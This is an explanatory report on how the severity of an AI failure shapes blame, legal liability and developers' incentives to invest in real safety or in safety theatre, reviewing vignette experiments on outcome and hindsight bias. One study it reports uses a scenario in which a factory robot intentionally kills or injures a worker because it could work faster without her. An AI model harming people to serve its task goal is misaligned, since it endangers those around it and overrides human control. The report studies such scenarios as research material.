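# How the severity of an AI failure shapes blame and developers' incentives to invest in safety

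## What outcome-driven blame is and why it matters for AI developers

Outcome-driven blame is the tendency to blame people for how their actions turned out, and not only for what they did and what they knew at the time. It is an old problem in medicine, accident law and management, where people have to judge decisions after the results are known. It now matters for AI developers too, because the same defect can cause little harm in one setting and severe harm in another, and because the blame for one failure may influence what a developer does to prevent the next.

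In a hypothetical case, a company trains an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands itself. A software firm builds the agent into a maintenance tool and sells the tool to hospitals. The agent occasionally misreads a file path and deletes the wrong folder. The company knows about this flaw and has added a confirmation step before each deletion, but its tests show that a wrong deletion still happens about once in 10,000 clean-up jobs. The company decides that this is good enough and releases the agent.

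A hospital technician tells the agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the wrong folder. In one version, the folder holds dummy files for testing software, and the technician restores it in ten minutes. In the other, it holds the records of several thousand patients, and the hospital cancels operations while staff rebuild the records from paper. The flaw, the confirmation step, the test results, the decision to release and the technician's instruction are the same in both versions. Only the folder's contents differ, and the developer had no control over them. The first version is a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but by luck did not.

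### Three separate effects

In a vignette experiment, people judge short written stories that differ only in the detail under test. Here, one group would read one version and another group the other, and both would answer questions about the developer. The choice of questions determines what the experiment can show.

Suppose readers judge whether releasing the agent was a sound decision. If readers of the hospital version rate the decision lower, they show outcome bias, which means they judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, although the decision and the knowledge behind it are the same. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information arriving only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. A judge who knows everything the decision-maker knew should therefore give the same rating whichever folder the agent deleted.

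Readers could instead be asked how likely a wrong deletion seemed at the time of release. Their answers could then show hindsight bias, which is the belief, once an event has happened, that it was more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish several levels of it, including the belief that the event had to happen and the stronger belief that one knew it would. The invented case leaves little room for either as long as it states the test result of one in 10,000. Without that figure, readers would have to guess what the developer could have expected, already knowing that operations were cancelled. Baron and Hershey gave their participants the probabilities for this reason, to separate the outcome's direct effect on the rating from any effect through a changed estimate of the odds.

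The severity effect is the rise in blame as the harm gets larger, with conduct held constant. A reader can consistently believe that the release was reasonable, that the risk was tiny, and that the developer still deserves more blame for cancelled operations than for lost dummy files. Psychologists distinguish how wrong an act is from how much blame it deserves, and *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) examined this distinction directly. Outcome bias changes how people judge the decision, hindsight bias changes their estimate of the probability of harm, and the severity effect changes how much blame they assign.

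Outside the laboratory, they occur together. Jurors who have come to see the deletion as predictable will also tend to think a reasonable company would have done more to prevent it. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) explains how this mistake about probability leads to a finding of carelessness.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

It is still reasonable to learn from results. According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge from hindsight is useful for present and future choices, but it misleads when people use it to judge someone who could not have had it at the time. After the hospital disaster, the developer should fix the path error, however people judge the original release.

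Real outsiders also know less than the readers of the story. They do not know the test results, and the developer may have reasons to keep quiet about them. Baron and Hershey accept that under such conditions a bad outcome is a reasonable clue to a bad decision, and the clue can be strong. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with one wrong deletion per 10,000 jobs, and half are careless, with one per 1,000. An outsider who picks a job at random and finds a wrong deletion should put the chance that its developer is careless at ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent. But this inference rests on the deletion, which happened in both versions of the story. The loss of patient records adds nothing to it unless careless developers also tend to have worse accidents, for instance because they skip the safeguards that limit damage. Otherwise, the deletion of a test folder is equally strong evidence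 of carelessness, and someone who is outraged only by the hospital case ignores it.

Scholars disagree about whether the severity effect is an error, a question philosophers discuss as moral luck. Class notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 15* state the principle that makes the effect look unfair, which is that nobody deserves a different moral assessment because of factors beyond their control. Baron and Hershey, however, think it is generally sensible to punish worse consequences more heavily, because severity is some evidence of how negligent someone was and a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others. *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that punishing harmful outcomes can be the more efficient way to discourage harm when intentions are hard or costly to establish.

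Calling hindsight a bias implies that estimates made after an event are less accurate than those made before it. Peters points out that researchers had only compared the two sets of estimates with each other, and had not tested which were closer to the truth. If developers are too optimistic before release, an estimate made after a failure could be more accurate, and blame based on it could deter more efficiently. That blame would still hold developers to a standard that no reasonable person would have recognised at the time.

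### Who takes the blame and who pays

The invented case has five candidates for blame. The developer is the company that built the AI model, and the deployer, here the software firm, offers it in a product. The user, here the technician, operates or instructs it. The victims are the patients and the hospital, and critics may well ask why the hospital kept no second copy of its records. The fifth is the AI system itself. As the Justice Speakers Institute notes in a discussion of negligence law, developers, deployers and end users can each add to the risk, so there is often a valid criticism to make of each.

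Blame is a moral judgement that someone is at fault, while liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm. The difference is clearest for the AI system itself. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) argue that genuine blame requires an agent who caused the event, because people "blame people, not physics", and it is not obvious whether an AI system counts as such an agent. Legally, the system is not a person and owns nothing, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay. The law firm A&O Shearman, summarising a British legal taskforce's statement on AI, says liability for a chatbot's false statements arises when a legal person makes or adopts them, or when the chatbot makes them on such a person's behalf.

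When people blame only the AI system, therefore, no person or company faces any consequences. Blame may also shift from the system to the user or the victim, rather than to the company that deployed it, which is called blame leakage. The technician is an easy target because they typed the instruction and clicked through the confirmation step. Legal duties of human oversight could turn the overseer into a "liability sponge" for defects in the system, according to an article in the Harvard JOLT Digest.

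A company's liability for an AI failure depends largely on which rule a court applies. Under negligence, a company is liable only if it took less than reasonable care, however bad the result. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The paper *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) lists dynamite users, lion tamers and the makers of faulty chainsaws among those already subject to strict liability, and warns against extending it to every harm from AI.

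Outcome-driven blame can affect negligence verdicts even though the court is judging conduct, because knowing the outcome can distort a juror's estimate of the expected loss. American courts often measure reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is negligent if B < P × L, meaning that the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose that 99 wrong deletions in 100 cost nothing and the hundredth, the hospital case, costs $5 million. The average loss is then $50,000, and at one wrong deletion in 10,000 jobs the expected loss is $5 per job. Copying every folder before deletion would prevent the loss but cost $8 per job, so a developer that didn't do it was not negligent. A juror with hindsight bias who believes the true rate was one in 2,000 gets an expected loss of $25 and finds against the developer. A juror who uses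 the right probability but replaces the average loss with the hospital's $5 million gets $500 and also finds against the developer. If the same error had been a near miss, there would have been no lawsuit.

Under strict liability, the developer owes the $5 million whether or not anyone thinks it was careless. Peters reports that two legal scholars recommended wider use of strict liability for this reason, as a remedy for hindsight bias. The size of the harm still determines how much the developer owes, but it does so openly and without distorting a verdict on the developer's care. According to one Lawfare article, however, strict liability and similar approaches focus attention on the technology and let AI engineers distance themselves from the harm, whereas negligence directs scrutiny at the people who made the choices.

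### From blame to risk reduction or theatre

The hypothesis under test has three steps. First, how much blame a developer gets for a failure depends heavily on how much damage the failure happened to do. Second, blame leads to costs for the developer through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Third, those costs change what developers do. They may respond with risk reduction, which lowers the chance or size of harm, or with safety theatre, which makes them look careful but barely changes either.

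In the invented case, copying folders before deletion reduces risk, whereas a published charter on responsible deletion and a longer warning that every technician clicks away are theatre. Both approaches can make sense to a company that is only watching its costs. Its expected cost is roughly the chance of an accident, times the damage, times the chance that others hold the company at fault. Copying the folders reduces the damage, while the charter changes neither the likelihood of an accident nor the damage and affects only the chance of being held at fault.

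Security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, according to Popik's history of the phrase, *Security Theater*. "Safetywashing", modelled on greenwashing, became widely used in AI circles after Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing* to describe people who misleadingly present their work as good for AI safety. But a commenter on that post remembered hearing the term in AI ethics circles in 2018.

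Schneier also gives a reason to expect security theatre after a disaster. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) argues that frightened people need to see something done, that leaders respond with measures shaped by the details of the last attack, and that the most effective defences, such as intelligence and investigation, are largely invisible. Theatre doesn't require stupidity or bad faith. In a paper quoted in Schneier (2025), *Rational Astrologies and Security*, John Kelsey and Schneier point out that an organisation facing a problem without a good solution may still need to persuade regulators, customers or "a judge and jury" that it did all that anyone could do. Such displays have some value under negligence law because courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, as a guide to AI liability in Lawfare explains.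 This holds whether or not a given standard does much to prevent harm.

Outcome-driven blame could change developers' behavior in several ways. Peters fears that biased verdicts will push companies into more accident prevention than the foreseeable risks justify, which would reduce risk but cost too much. Developers might also look less closely at their own systems. The company in the hypothetical case knew its error rate because it ran tests, and a plaintiff's lawyer would show those tests to the jury. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) "actively perverse" in certain respects and stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. Companies might also say less. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), an article by a practising lawyer on the growing use of negligence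 claims over AI, includes advice to be cautious when talking about a commitment to best practices.

It is hard to tell whether an AI company's safety work reduces risk or is only for show. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the analogy with greenwashing because outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. Research benchmarks do not settle the matter by themselves. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety at all.

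Different kinds of evidence cover different steps between an AI failure and investment in safety. In vignette experiments, researchers can change the result while holding conduct constant, so they can test whether outcomes drive blame and how people divide it among user, developer and machine. These experiments involve no real money or companies. Court cases and the aftermath of real accidents provide evidence on whether blame leads to costs, and for whom, but no two accidents differ only in severity. Economic models predict what a cost-minimising company would do under a given rule, if the models' assumptions hold. Experiments in which people make decisions and are then judged by the results show how real people respond, on a small scale. Records from disaster policy, medicine and data security show what institutions did over years or decades after bad outcomes, in fields where harm is easier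 to count than in AI. The only evidence about AI developers themselves is what they spend, publish and let outsiders check. It is also the hardest to tie to blame, since a company may have many reasons for the same safety measure.

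## Experiments on how a bad outcome changes judgments of a decision

To study how outcomes affect blame, psychologists have mostly used stories about individuals, such as a surgeon, a farmer or a driver. Legal scholars have also used stories about a city and a railroad. These experiments test the first step of the hypothesis, the link between damage and blame.

### Surgery and roulette

Baron and Hershey's first experiment had 20 students. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded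 and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between. This probably made the gap smaller, because many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, they rated the success higher in 44 per cent of matched pairs and the failure higher in 9 per cent.

The physician may have known something the story left out, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. They gave the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. They gave taking the $200 a rating of 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, so their opinion of his choice depended partly on the result of a gamble he had turned down.

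Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no, but they still showed outcome bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up in much larger ones. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was wider when the physician had made the decision (Cohen's d of 1.10) than when the patient had (0.77). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

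Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 Americans a version of the case for *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of survey answers. The successful operation in this version was the riskier one, so by the odds alone it was the worse decision, but participants still rated it higher. About a month later, the same people answered the same question and again rated the successful operation higher. The repeated result suggests that the effect is stable, but it is not an independent replication because each participant saw the same ending both times.

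Participants in the larger samples did not share the students' view that outcomes are irrelevant. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still showed outcome bias (d = 0.64). The others may have been defending a rating they had just given, or they may really think that a decision is good if it turns out well.

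### How a bad ending raises blame

Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants to find out how a bad outcome leads to blame. They preregistered all ten, filing their plans before collecting the data. Their main story is about a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her seasonal workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in earlier years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

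Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely (d = 0.66) and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year (d = 0.78). They agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which is roughly how American criminal law defines negligence (d = 0.61). They also blamed her more (d = 0.70) and wanted a harsher punishment (d = 1.18). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.70 means a random reader of the fatal ending blames her more than a random reader of the harmless one about 69 per cent of the time.

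Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The ending raised the perceived probability, which raised perceived negligence, which in turn raised blame. Once they accounted for probability and negligence, the ending had no significant effect of its own on blame. Most of this reasoning is sound, since someone who ignores a likelier danger does deserve more blame. The mistake is in the first step, where hindsight bias inflates the probability. For punishment, only about a third of the effect passed through probability and negligence, and the rest came directly from the deaths.

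Mediation analysis cannot rule out that people first decide to blame someone and then adjust the probability to fit. Fixing the probability and then measuring blame is a more convincing test. In another experiment, an expert witness told participants that the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent. The differences in perceived probability and negligence were no longer significant, but the difference in blame fell only to 0.38. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a crossing, the same change reduced the difference in blame from 0.52 to 0.40. Hindsight bias therefore seems to account for between a quarter and a half of the extra blame. Its true share could be larger, because more than half of the participants in the flood experiment still put the probability above 5 per cent.

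Attention may explain some of the remaining effect. Baron and Hershey suspected that a patient's death during surgery makes the arguments against operating seem stronger, even to someone who knows the odds. Participants' ratings of those arguments fitted this idea when a physician had chosen the surgery but not when the patient had, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

### Whether the extra blame is a bias

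A judgement is biased only by comparison with some standard, and Kneer and Skoczeń used the participants' own standard. They showed participants both endings side by side, with two farmers who had made the same choice. Participants who believed that outcomes matter could rate the unlucky farmer worse, but more than 60 per cent blamed both farmers equally. In the speeding story, 86 per cent blamed both people equally. However, only about half of the participants in each story gave both people the same punishment.

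They conclude that the outcome's effect on perceived probability, negligence and blame is a bias, although they call the evidence on blame tentative. They do not call its effect on punishment a bias, because people still punish the bad outcome more when they see both cases side by side. But the effect was only about half as large in that comparison, so they suspect that people who see a single case punish more than their own principles support.

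With the side-by-side method, participants can see what the researchers changed and may want to look consistent. The wording of the question matters too. Cushman's 2008 experiments found that blame, like punishment, depends strongly on outcomes. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that results may differ between studies because some ask whether someone "deserves blame" and others whether someone "is blameworthy".

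### Jurors and judges

Legal experiments come closer to a negligence trial by testing whether a precaution that looked unnecessary beforehand looks obligatory after an accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played a 30-minute recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether the city of Duluth should pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator in winter, given that a flood would cost $1 million. The other group acted as jurors after a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and flooded a bakery. Both groups were told that, under the usual negligence formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

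The committee members and the jurors were given practically the same testimony, but 24 per cent of the committee members wanted the city to hire the operator, while 56.9 per cent of the jurors found it liable for not doing so. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

However, people who wanted the operator beforehand gave an average estimate of 15.85 per cent, and people who held the city liable afterwards gave 17.78 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that jurors might have settled on liability and then picked a number above 10 per cent to match, but they still think hindsight bias drove the verdicts.

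Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan in which 84 German judges read a criminal case either with or without the harmful outcome. Those who knew the outcome considered it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence, and the increase in perceived foreseeability explained the increase in negligence findings. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked about harm in general rather than the specific harm that had occurred. The judges were young, 31 on average, with at most eight years of trial experience. Oeberst and Goeckenjan describe earlier evidence on judges as sparse and mixed, whereas Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, cites research in which American judges showed as much hindsight bias as laypeople.

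Peters doubts that these results transfer directly to real trials, where the stakes are higher, the facts are richer and jurors argue with one another. Other tendencies, such as jurors' distrust of plaintiffs' motives, favour defendants. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that most lawsuits settle, so individual lawyers and clients usually decide what a case is worth without jury deliberation. The experiments may therefore be more realistic for companies that expect to settle.

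### Whether more harm means more blame

Most of these experiments compare harm with no harm, such as an accident with a near miss, rather than more severe harm with less severe harm. The evidence for an effect of severity is less consistent.

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railroad and a stretch of track that had been declared hazardous. Some judged, before any accident, whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains there. Others judged, after an accident, whether it was liable for punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are added to compensation. Hindsight made a large difference on almost every measure. The accident caused $240,000 in damage for some participants and $24 million for others, but this difference had no effect on any measure.

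A sum of money may mean little to people who have no other accident to compare it with, and injuries may be easier to grasp. In an experiment that Peters describes, anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. Their ratings of appropriate care were 31 per cent lower when they believed the injury was permanent rather than temporary. Peters finds the research on severity inconsistent overall, though most studies link worse injuries to more fault.

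Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis pooled earlier studies of severity and responsibility. Nobes et al. (2023) cite it among many studies showing that outcomes strongly affect moral judgements. *To Blame is Human*, a more recent quantitative review of large-scale crises, examines whether the link between severity and blame depends on the type of crisis and on whether researchers asked about "blame" or "responsibility". Kneer and Skoczeń combined the results from their two stories to compare harm with no harm. They found an effect on punishment above 0.56 in every version of the experiment, measured in units almost identical to Cohen's d.

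If the railroad result is typical, how much people blame a company depends mainly on whether a failure hurts anyone, and much less on the size of the loss. That would still weaken the incentive to fix a fault that has so far caused only near misses.

### Punishment as a lesson

Martin and Cushman (2016) told participants about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. When two children were hiding in the pile and died, 94 per cent of participants wanted to punish the driver, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison. When the pile contained only large sticks, 85 per cent wanted no punishment.

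Martin and Cushman defend this pattern by arguing that punishment is a way of teaching. Other people can see the harm but not what the driver was thinking, and a penalty after harm gives people a reason to check the leaves next time. If they are right, punishment should depend on outcomes, while judgements of character and care should depend on the person's state of mind. The experiments largely support this, because outcomes affect punishment directly and people still endorse the difference in punishment when they see both cases.

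The size of the effect is harder to defend. People who considered both outcomes reduced the difference in punishment by about half or more, but if they were deliberately punishing bad outcomes more in order to teach, they should have kept that difference after reflection.

It is also unclear what punishing a bad outcome teaches. Baron and Hershey compare outcomes to cards drawn from a deck. A draw is informative if the mix of cards is unknown, but not if the deck is an ordinary one. In the flood story with the expert witness, everyone knew the chance was 5 per cent, so the flood revealed nothing new about the risk, yet participants still punished the unlucky farmer more (d = 0.63). A penalty can motivate people even if it conveys no information, but only the people it reaches. If the chance of a flood is 5 per cent a year, about 60 per cent of farmers who never install protection will go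 ten years without a flood, and they will learn from experience that skipping it saves money. Similarly, most participants would have taught nothing to the driver who hit the sticks, who took the same risk as the one who killed the children.

The rare penalty could make up for this if it were large enough and people thought about it in advance. Vignettes cannot show whether people would think about it, because they measure only what punishment people want to impose. Testing that requires experiments in which paid decision-makers face real penalties.

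### Attempts to remove the bias

Warnings are the simplest remedy, but they have a poor record. In a third version of the Duluth trial, the judge told jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the events could have turned out differently. This made little difference: 56.0 per cent found the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of jurors who got no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the experiments in which considering alternatives had worked made people write them down or state them, not just think of them.

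Conklin suspected that jurors get such warnings too late, after hearing what happened, and so warned people before they read the case. In two stories, about a prank and a political rally, the average estimate of the likelihood of injury was 56.0 per cent without the warning and 41.9 per cent with it. The experiment had only 132 participants. Because no group judged the cases without knowing the outcome, it is unclear whether 41.9 per cent is too high, too low or close to an unbiased estimate. The warning also told people that they tend to overestimate, which could lower even the answers of people who were not overestimating.

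Kneer and Skoczeń compared several other methods using the same two stories. The table shows the remaining effect of the bad ending as Cohen's d, so lower numbers mean less influence.

| What participants saw | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Speeding: blame | Speeding: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending only | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Both endings side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | below 0.28 | 0.74 |
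| One ending, after estimating the risk | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Two possible endings, one marked as real | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| One ending, with an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending did not significantly reduce the effect on blame across the two stories combined. Describing both possible endings worked better, as did providing an expert's estimate. No method removed the effect on punishment.

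Describing alternative endings may be less useful with professionals. According to Conklin, a similar method made no difference with practising state judges, although mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes became less biased.

Courts could also split the trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the injuries. In a mock trial that Peters cites, defendants won more often when the trial was split, but plaintiffs who won received more money. Jurors can still guess that something went wrong because there is a trial. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that German criminal courts could not use this method because causing foreseeable harm is part of the offence.

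An independent estimate of the risk is therefore the most promising way to limit how much a bad outcome adds to blame. An AI developer could prepare one by having outsiders measure a system's failure rate before release. The estimate would protect a careful developer from some of the blame for bad luck, but it could also protect a careless one. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that expert estimates influence people so strongly that courts should take more care over who provides them. In American and British trials, the opposing parties choose the experts. If jurors accept a low figure from a company's own expert, that figure protects the company whether or not it is right.

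## Experiments that vary how much harm an AI failure causes

The stories about surgeons, farmers and drivers each involved one person making one choice, whereas several parties may be at fault when an AI fails. Experiments that varied the ending of stories about AI have also produced less consistent results than those that used stories about people.

### Two experiments on car accidents

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2021), in *The Blame Game*, asked 206 people in the UK to imagine being a passenger in a car that meets a hazard. Half read that a human was driving, and half that an autonomous system was. In one of the six scenarios, a child runs out from between parked cars and the car swerves. In the near miss, the car hits nothing. In the minor accident, it hits a parked car but injures nobody. In the major accident, it hits a parked car and the passenger suffers minor injuries, so even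 the worst ending was fairly mild. Everyone read all three endings of all six scenarios and rated how much blame the driver or the system deserved.

Blame rose steeply with severity. The effect size, η² (eta squared), was 0.396, so severity explained about 40 per cent of the variation in ratings left after accounting for the other factors and each person's general harshness. Researchers usually call 0.01 small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Severity had an even larger effect (0.479) on people's trust in the driver or system to drive safely in future, which could lose a carmaker customers.

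Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver only when the car had hit something. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) describes the same experiment in more detail and adds a second, in which 200 people read only about near misses and accidents with injuries. Participants again blamed the machine more after an accident, but tended to blame the human more after a near miss. The difference between a near miss and an accident therefore affected blame more when a machine was driving.

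Zhang and colleagues think this is because people expect machines to react faster than humans, and blame the machines when quick reactions fail to prevent an accident. Participants blamed the human more in a scenario where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, which an attentive person might have anticipated.

Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, found that severity had almost no effect on blame. Each of their 396 Australian participants read about one crash in which a car hit a pedestrian at an intersection. The pedestrian either walked away unhurt or died at the scene, and the car was manually driven, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they blamed the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government.

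Averaged over the five parties, participants assigned practically the same blame after a death as after a harmless collision (p = 0.981, where values below 0.05 count as significant). This was true for all three types of car. But participants blamed the government somewhat more after a death. That change differed significantly from the changes for the driver, the pedestrian and the vehicle, but not from the change for the manufacturer, and the differences were small.

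### Why the two results differ

Some of the disagreement is statistical. Suppose people's blame ratings have a standard deviation of three points because some people are harsher than others, and everyone adds exactly one point after an injury. If each person rates both endings, the differences in harshness cancel out and η² is 1. If different people rate the two endings, those differences obscure the same rise, and η² is only about 0.03. The 0.396 in the British experiment therefore can't be compared directly with figures from experiments in which each person saw one ending.

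Seeing every ending may also change the ratings. Someone who reads about only one crash, like the participants in the railroad experiment, has little to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues showed the three endings of each scenario one after another, in random order, so participants could rank them and probably guess what the researchers were interested in.

But comparison can also weaken the effect of an outcome. When Kneer and Skoczeń put two endings of the flood story side by side, the gap in blame became smaller, presumably because readers could see that both farmers had made the same choice. In the swerving stories, one car gets through cleanly and the others crash, so readers may reasonably conclude that the cars that crashed were driven less skilfully. The Australian story is closer to a test of severity alone, because the car hits the pedestrian in both versions and only the damage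 differs. However, Zhang and colleagues also found more blame for the accident with injuries than for the one without, although the driving was the same in both.

Pöllänen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may have seemed too futuristic to their participants to feel like a threat. They also deliberately wrote the stories in factual, unemotional language. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 200 people per ending, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Cohen's d of roughly 0.28, and the extra blame on a manufacturer may be no larger than that.

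### Who receives the extra blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found an effect of severity even though each participant read only one ending, so the number of endings that people see cannot be the whole explanation. In the stories, a hospital uses an AI system to assess emergency patients, and the system classifies a patient with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. After eight hours, the patient either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies. One experiment had 406 participants. Another, with 538, added stories about kidney failure.

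Participants rated the blame of the AI system, its developer and the hospital. Lima and colleagues call the hospital the system's "user", but its role is closer to a deployer's. The patient's death increased blame for all three, and most of all for the hospital. Converted to Cohen's d, the increases were roughly as follows:

| Party | First medical experiment | Second medical experiment |
|---|---|---|
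| Hospital | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Developer | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| AI system | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In some versions, the system unfairly gave the patient's gender or race as the reason for its decision. This increased blame on the developer more than the death did, but only slightly affected blame on the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it seems to control. The developer controls how the system makes and explains decisions, while the hospital controls where it is used and how much harm a wrong decision can do.

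If that is right, the size of the harm affects blame for the deployer more than blame for the developer. In the case of the deleted hospital folder, people would blame the extra harm mainly on whoever gave the agent access to patient records. The developer would get some extra blame too, but its incentive to prevent the worst outcomes would be weaker than the public anger suggests.

The medical stories don't vary severity alone, because the ending also gives evidence of whether the system made a mistake. If the patient dies of a heart attack, "non-critical" was the wrong classification, but it may have been right if the patient gets medication and nothing else happens. Some participants blamed nobody because they thought the decision was correct. Part of the extra blame after a death may therefore be a reasonable response to evidence of an error.

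*Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) presents stories in which a factory robot, George, causes obvious harm, and the severity of the harm differs between experiments. In one experiment, with 276 participants, George kills Lucy, who maintains the machines, by crushing her head. In another, with 186, it cuts her fingers and she soon returns to work. In a third, with 151, it stops taking commands, and the company loses about 20 per cent of its quarterly profit. Some participants read that George had malfunctioned, and others that it had acted intentionally after learning that it could work faster without Lucy.

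The table shows the average ratings after a malfunction. Blame is on a scale from 1 to 7, and punishment on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Party | Blame: death | Blame: minor injury | Blame: lost profit | Punishment: death | Punishment: minor injury | Punishment: lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5.94 | 4.86 | 4.56 | 80 | 58 | 49 |
| Company using the robot | 5.52 | 4.32 | 3.98 | 73 | 50 | 41 |
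| Robot | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.37 | 30 | 11 | 18 |

All three parties received about one point more blame after the death than after the minor injury. Unlike in the medical stories, blame for the developers rose almost as much as blame for the company using the robot. But Sullivan and Fosso Wamba recruited separate groups for the three experiments and did not test the differences between them. The groups may have differed in other ways, although the 22-point gap in punishment for the developers is probably too large to come from that alone.

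Participants also seem to have cared less about what had gone wrong when someone died. After the minor injury, they blamed the developers more if the robot had acted intentionally (5.39) than if it had malfunctioned (4.86). After the death, the ratings were 6.13 and 5.94, which is not a significant difference. The gap may have shrunk only because ratings that high leave little room for a further increase. But if the pattern is real, the accidents that draw the most blame give developers the least guidance about which faults people most want them to fix.

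Punishment also rose much less than harm did. Participants gave the developers 58 points for a cut finger and 80 for a death, so a developer trying to minimise its total punishment would rather prevent two cut fingers (116 points) than one death. The scale ends at 100, so participants could not have expressed a hundredfold difference, and courts and newspapers may react much more strongly to a death. But if real punishment followed this pattern, developers would have too little reason to concentrate on rare disasters.

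### When harm lowers the blame on the machine

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found a case in which a worse outcome reduced blame. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Across versions of the story, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not.

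The weather determines the outcome. In a dry season, the fertiliser severely pollutes the water and many people become ill, while in a rainy season, the rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody becomes ill. Jarvis acts the same way in both cases, and the outcome is not evidence of Jarvis's competence, so the story separates conduct from luck better than the stories about cars and hospitals do. Each of the 513 participants read one of the 12 versions and rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

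When Jarvis was a human or a company and did not know about the pollution, participants assigned more blame if people became ill. When Jarvis knew, the outcome made no significant difference. When Jarvis was a robot, participants assigned less blame if people became ill than if the rain prevented it. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

The evidence for the drop is weak. The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Each version had only about 43 people, and the significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for running two tests. The evidence is stronger that the outcome affected judgments of the robot differently from judgments of the human and the company (p < 0.001), and that participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company when people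 became ill.

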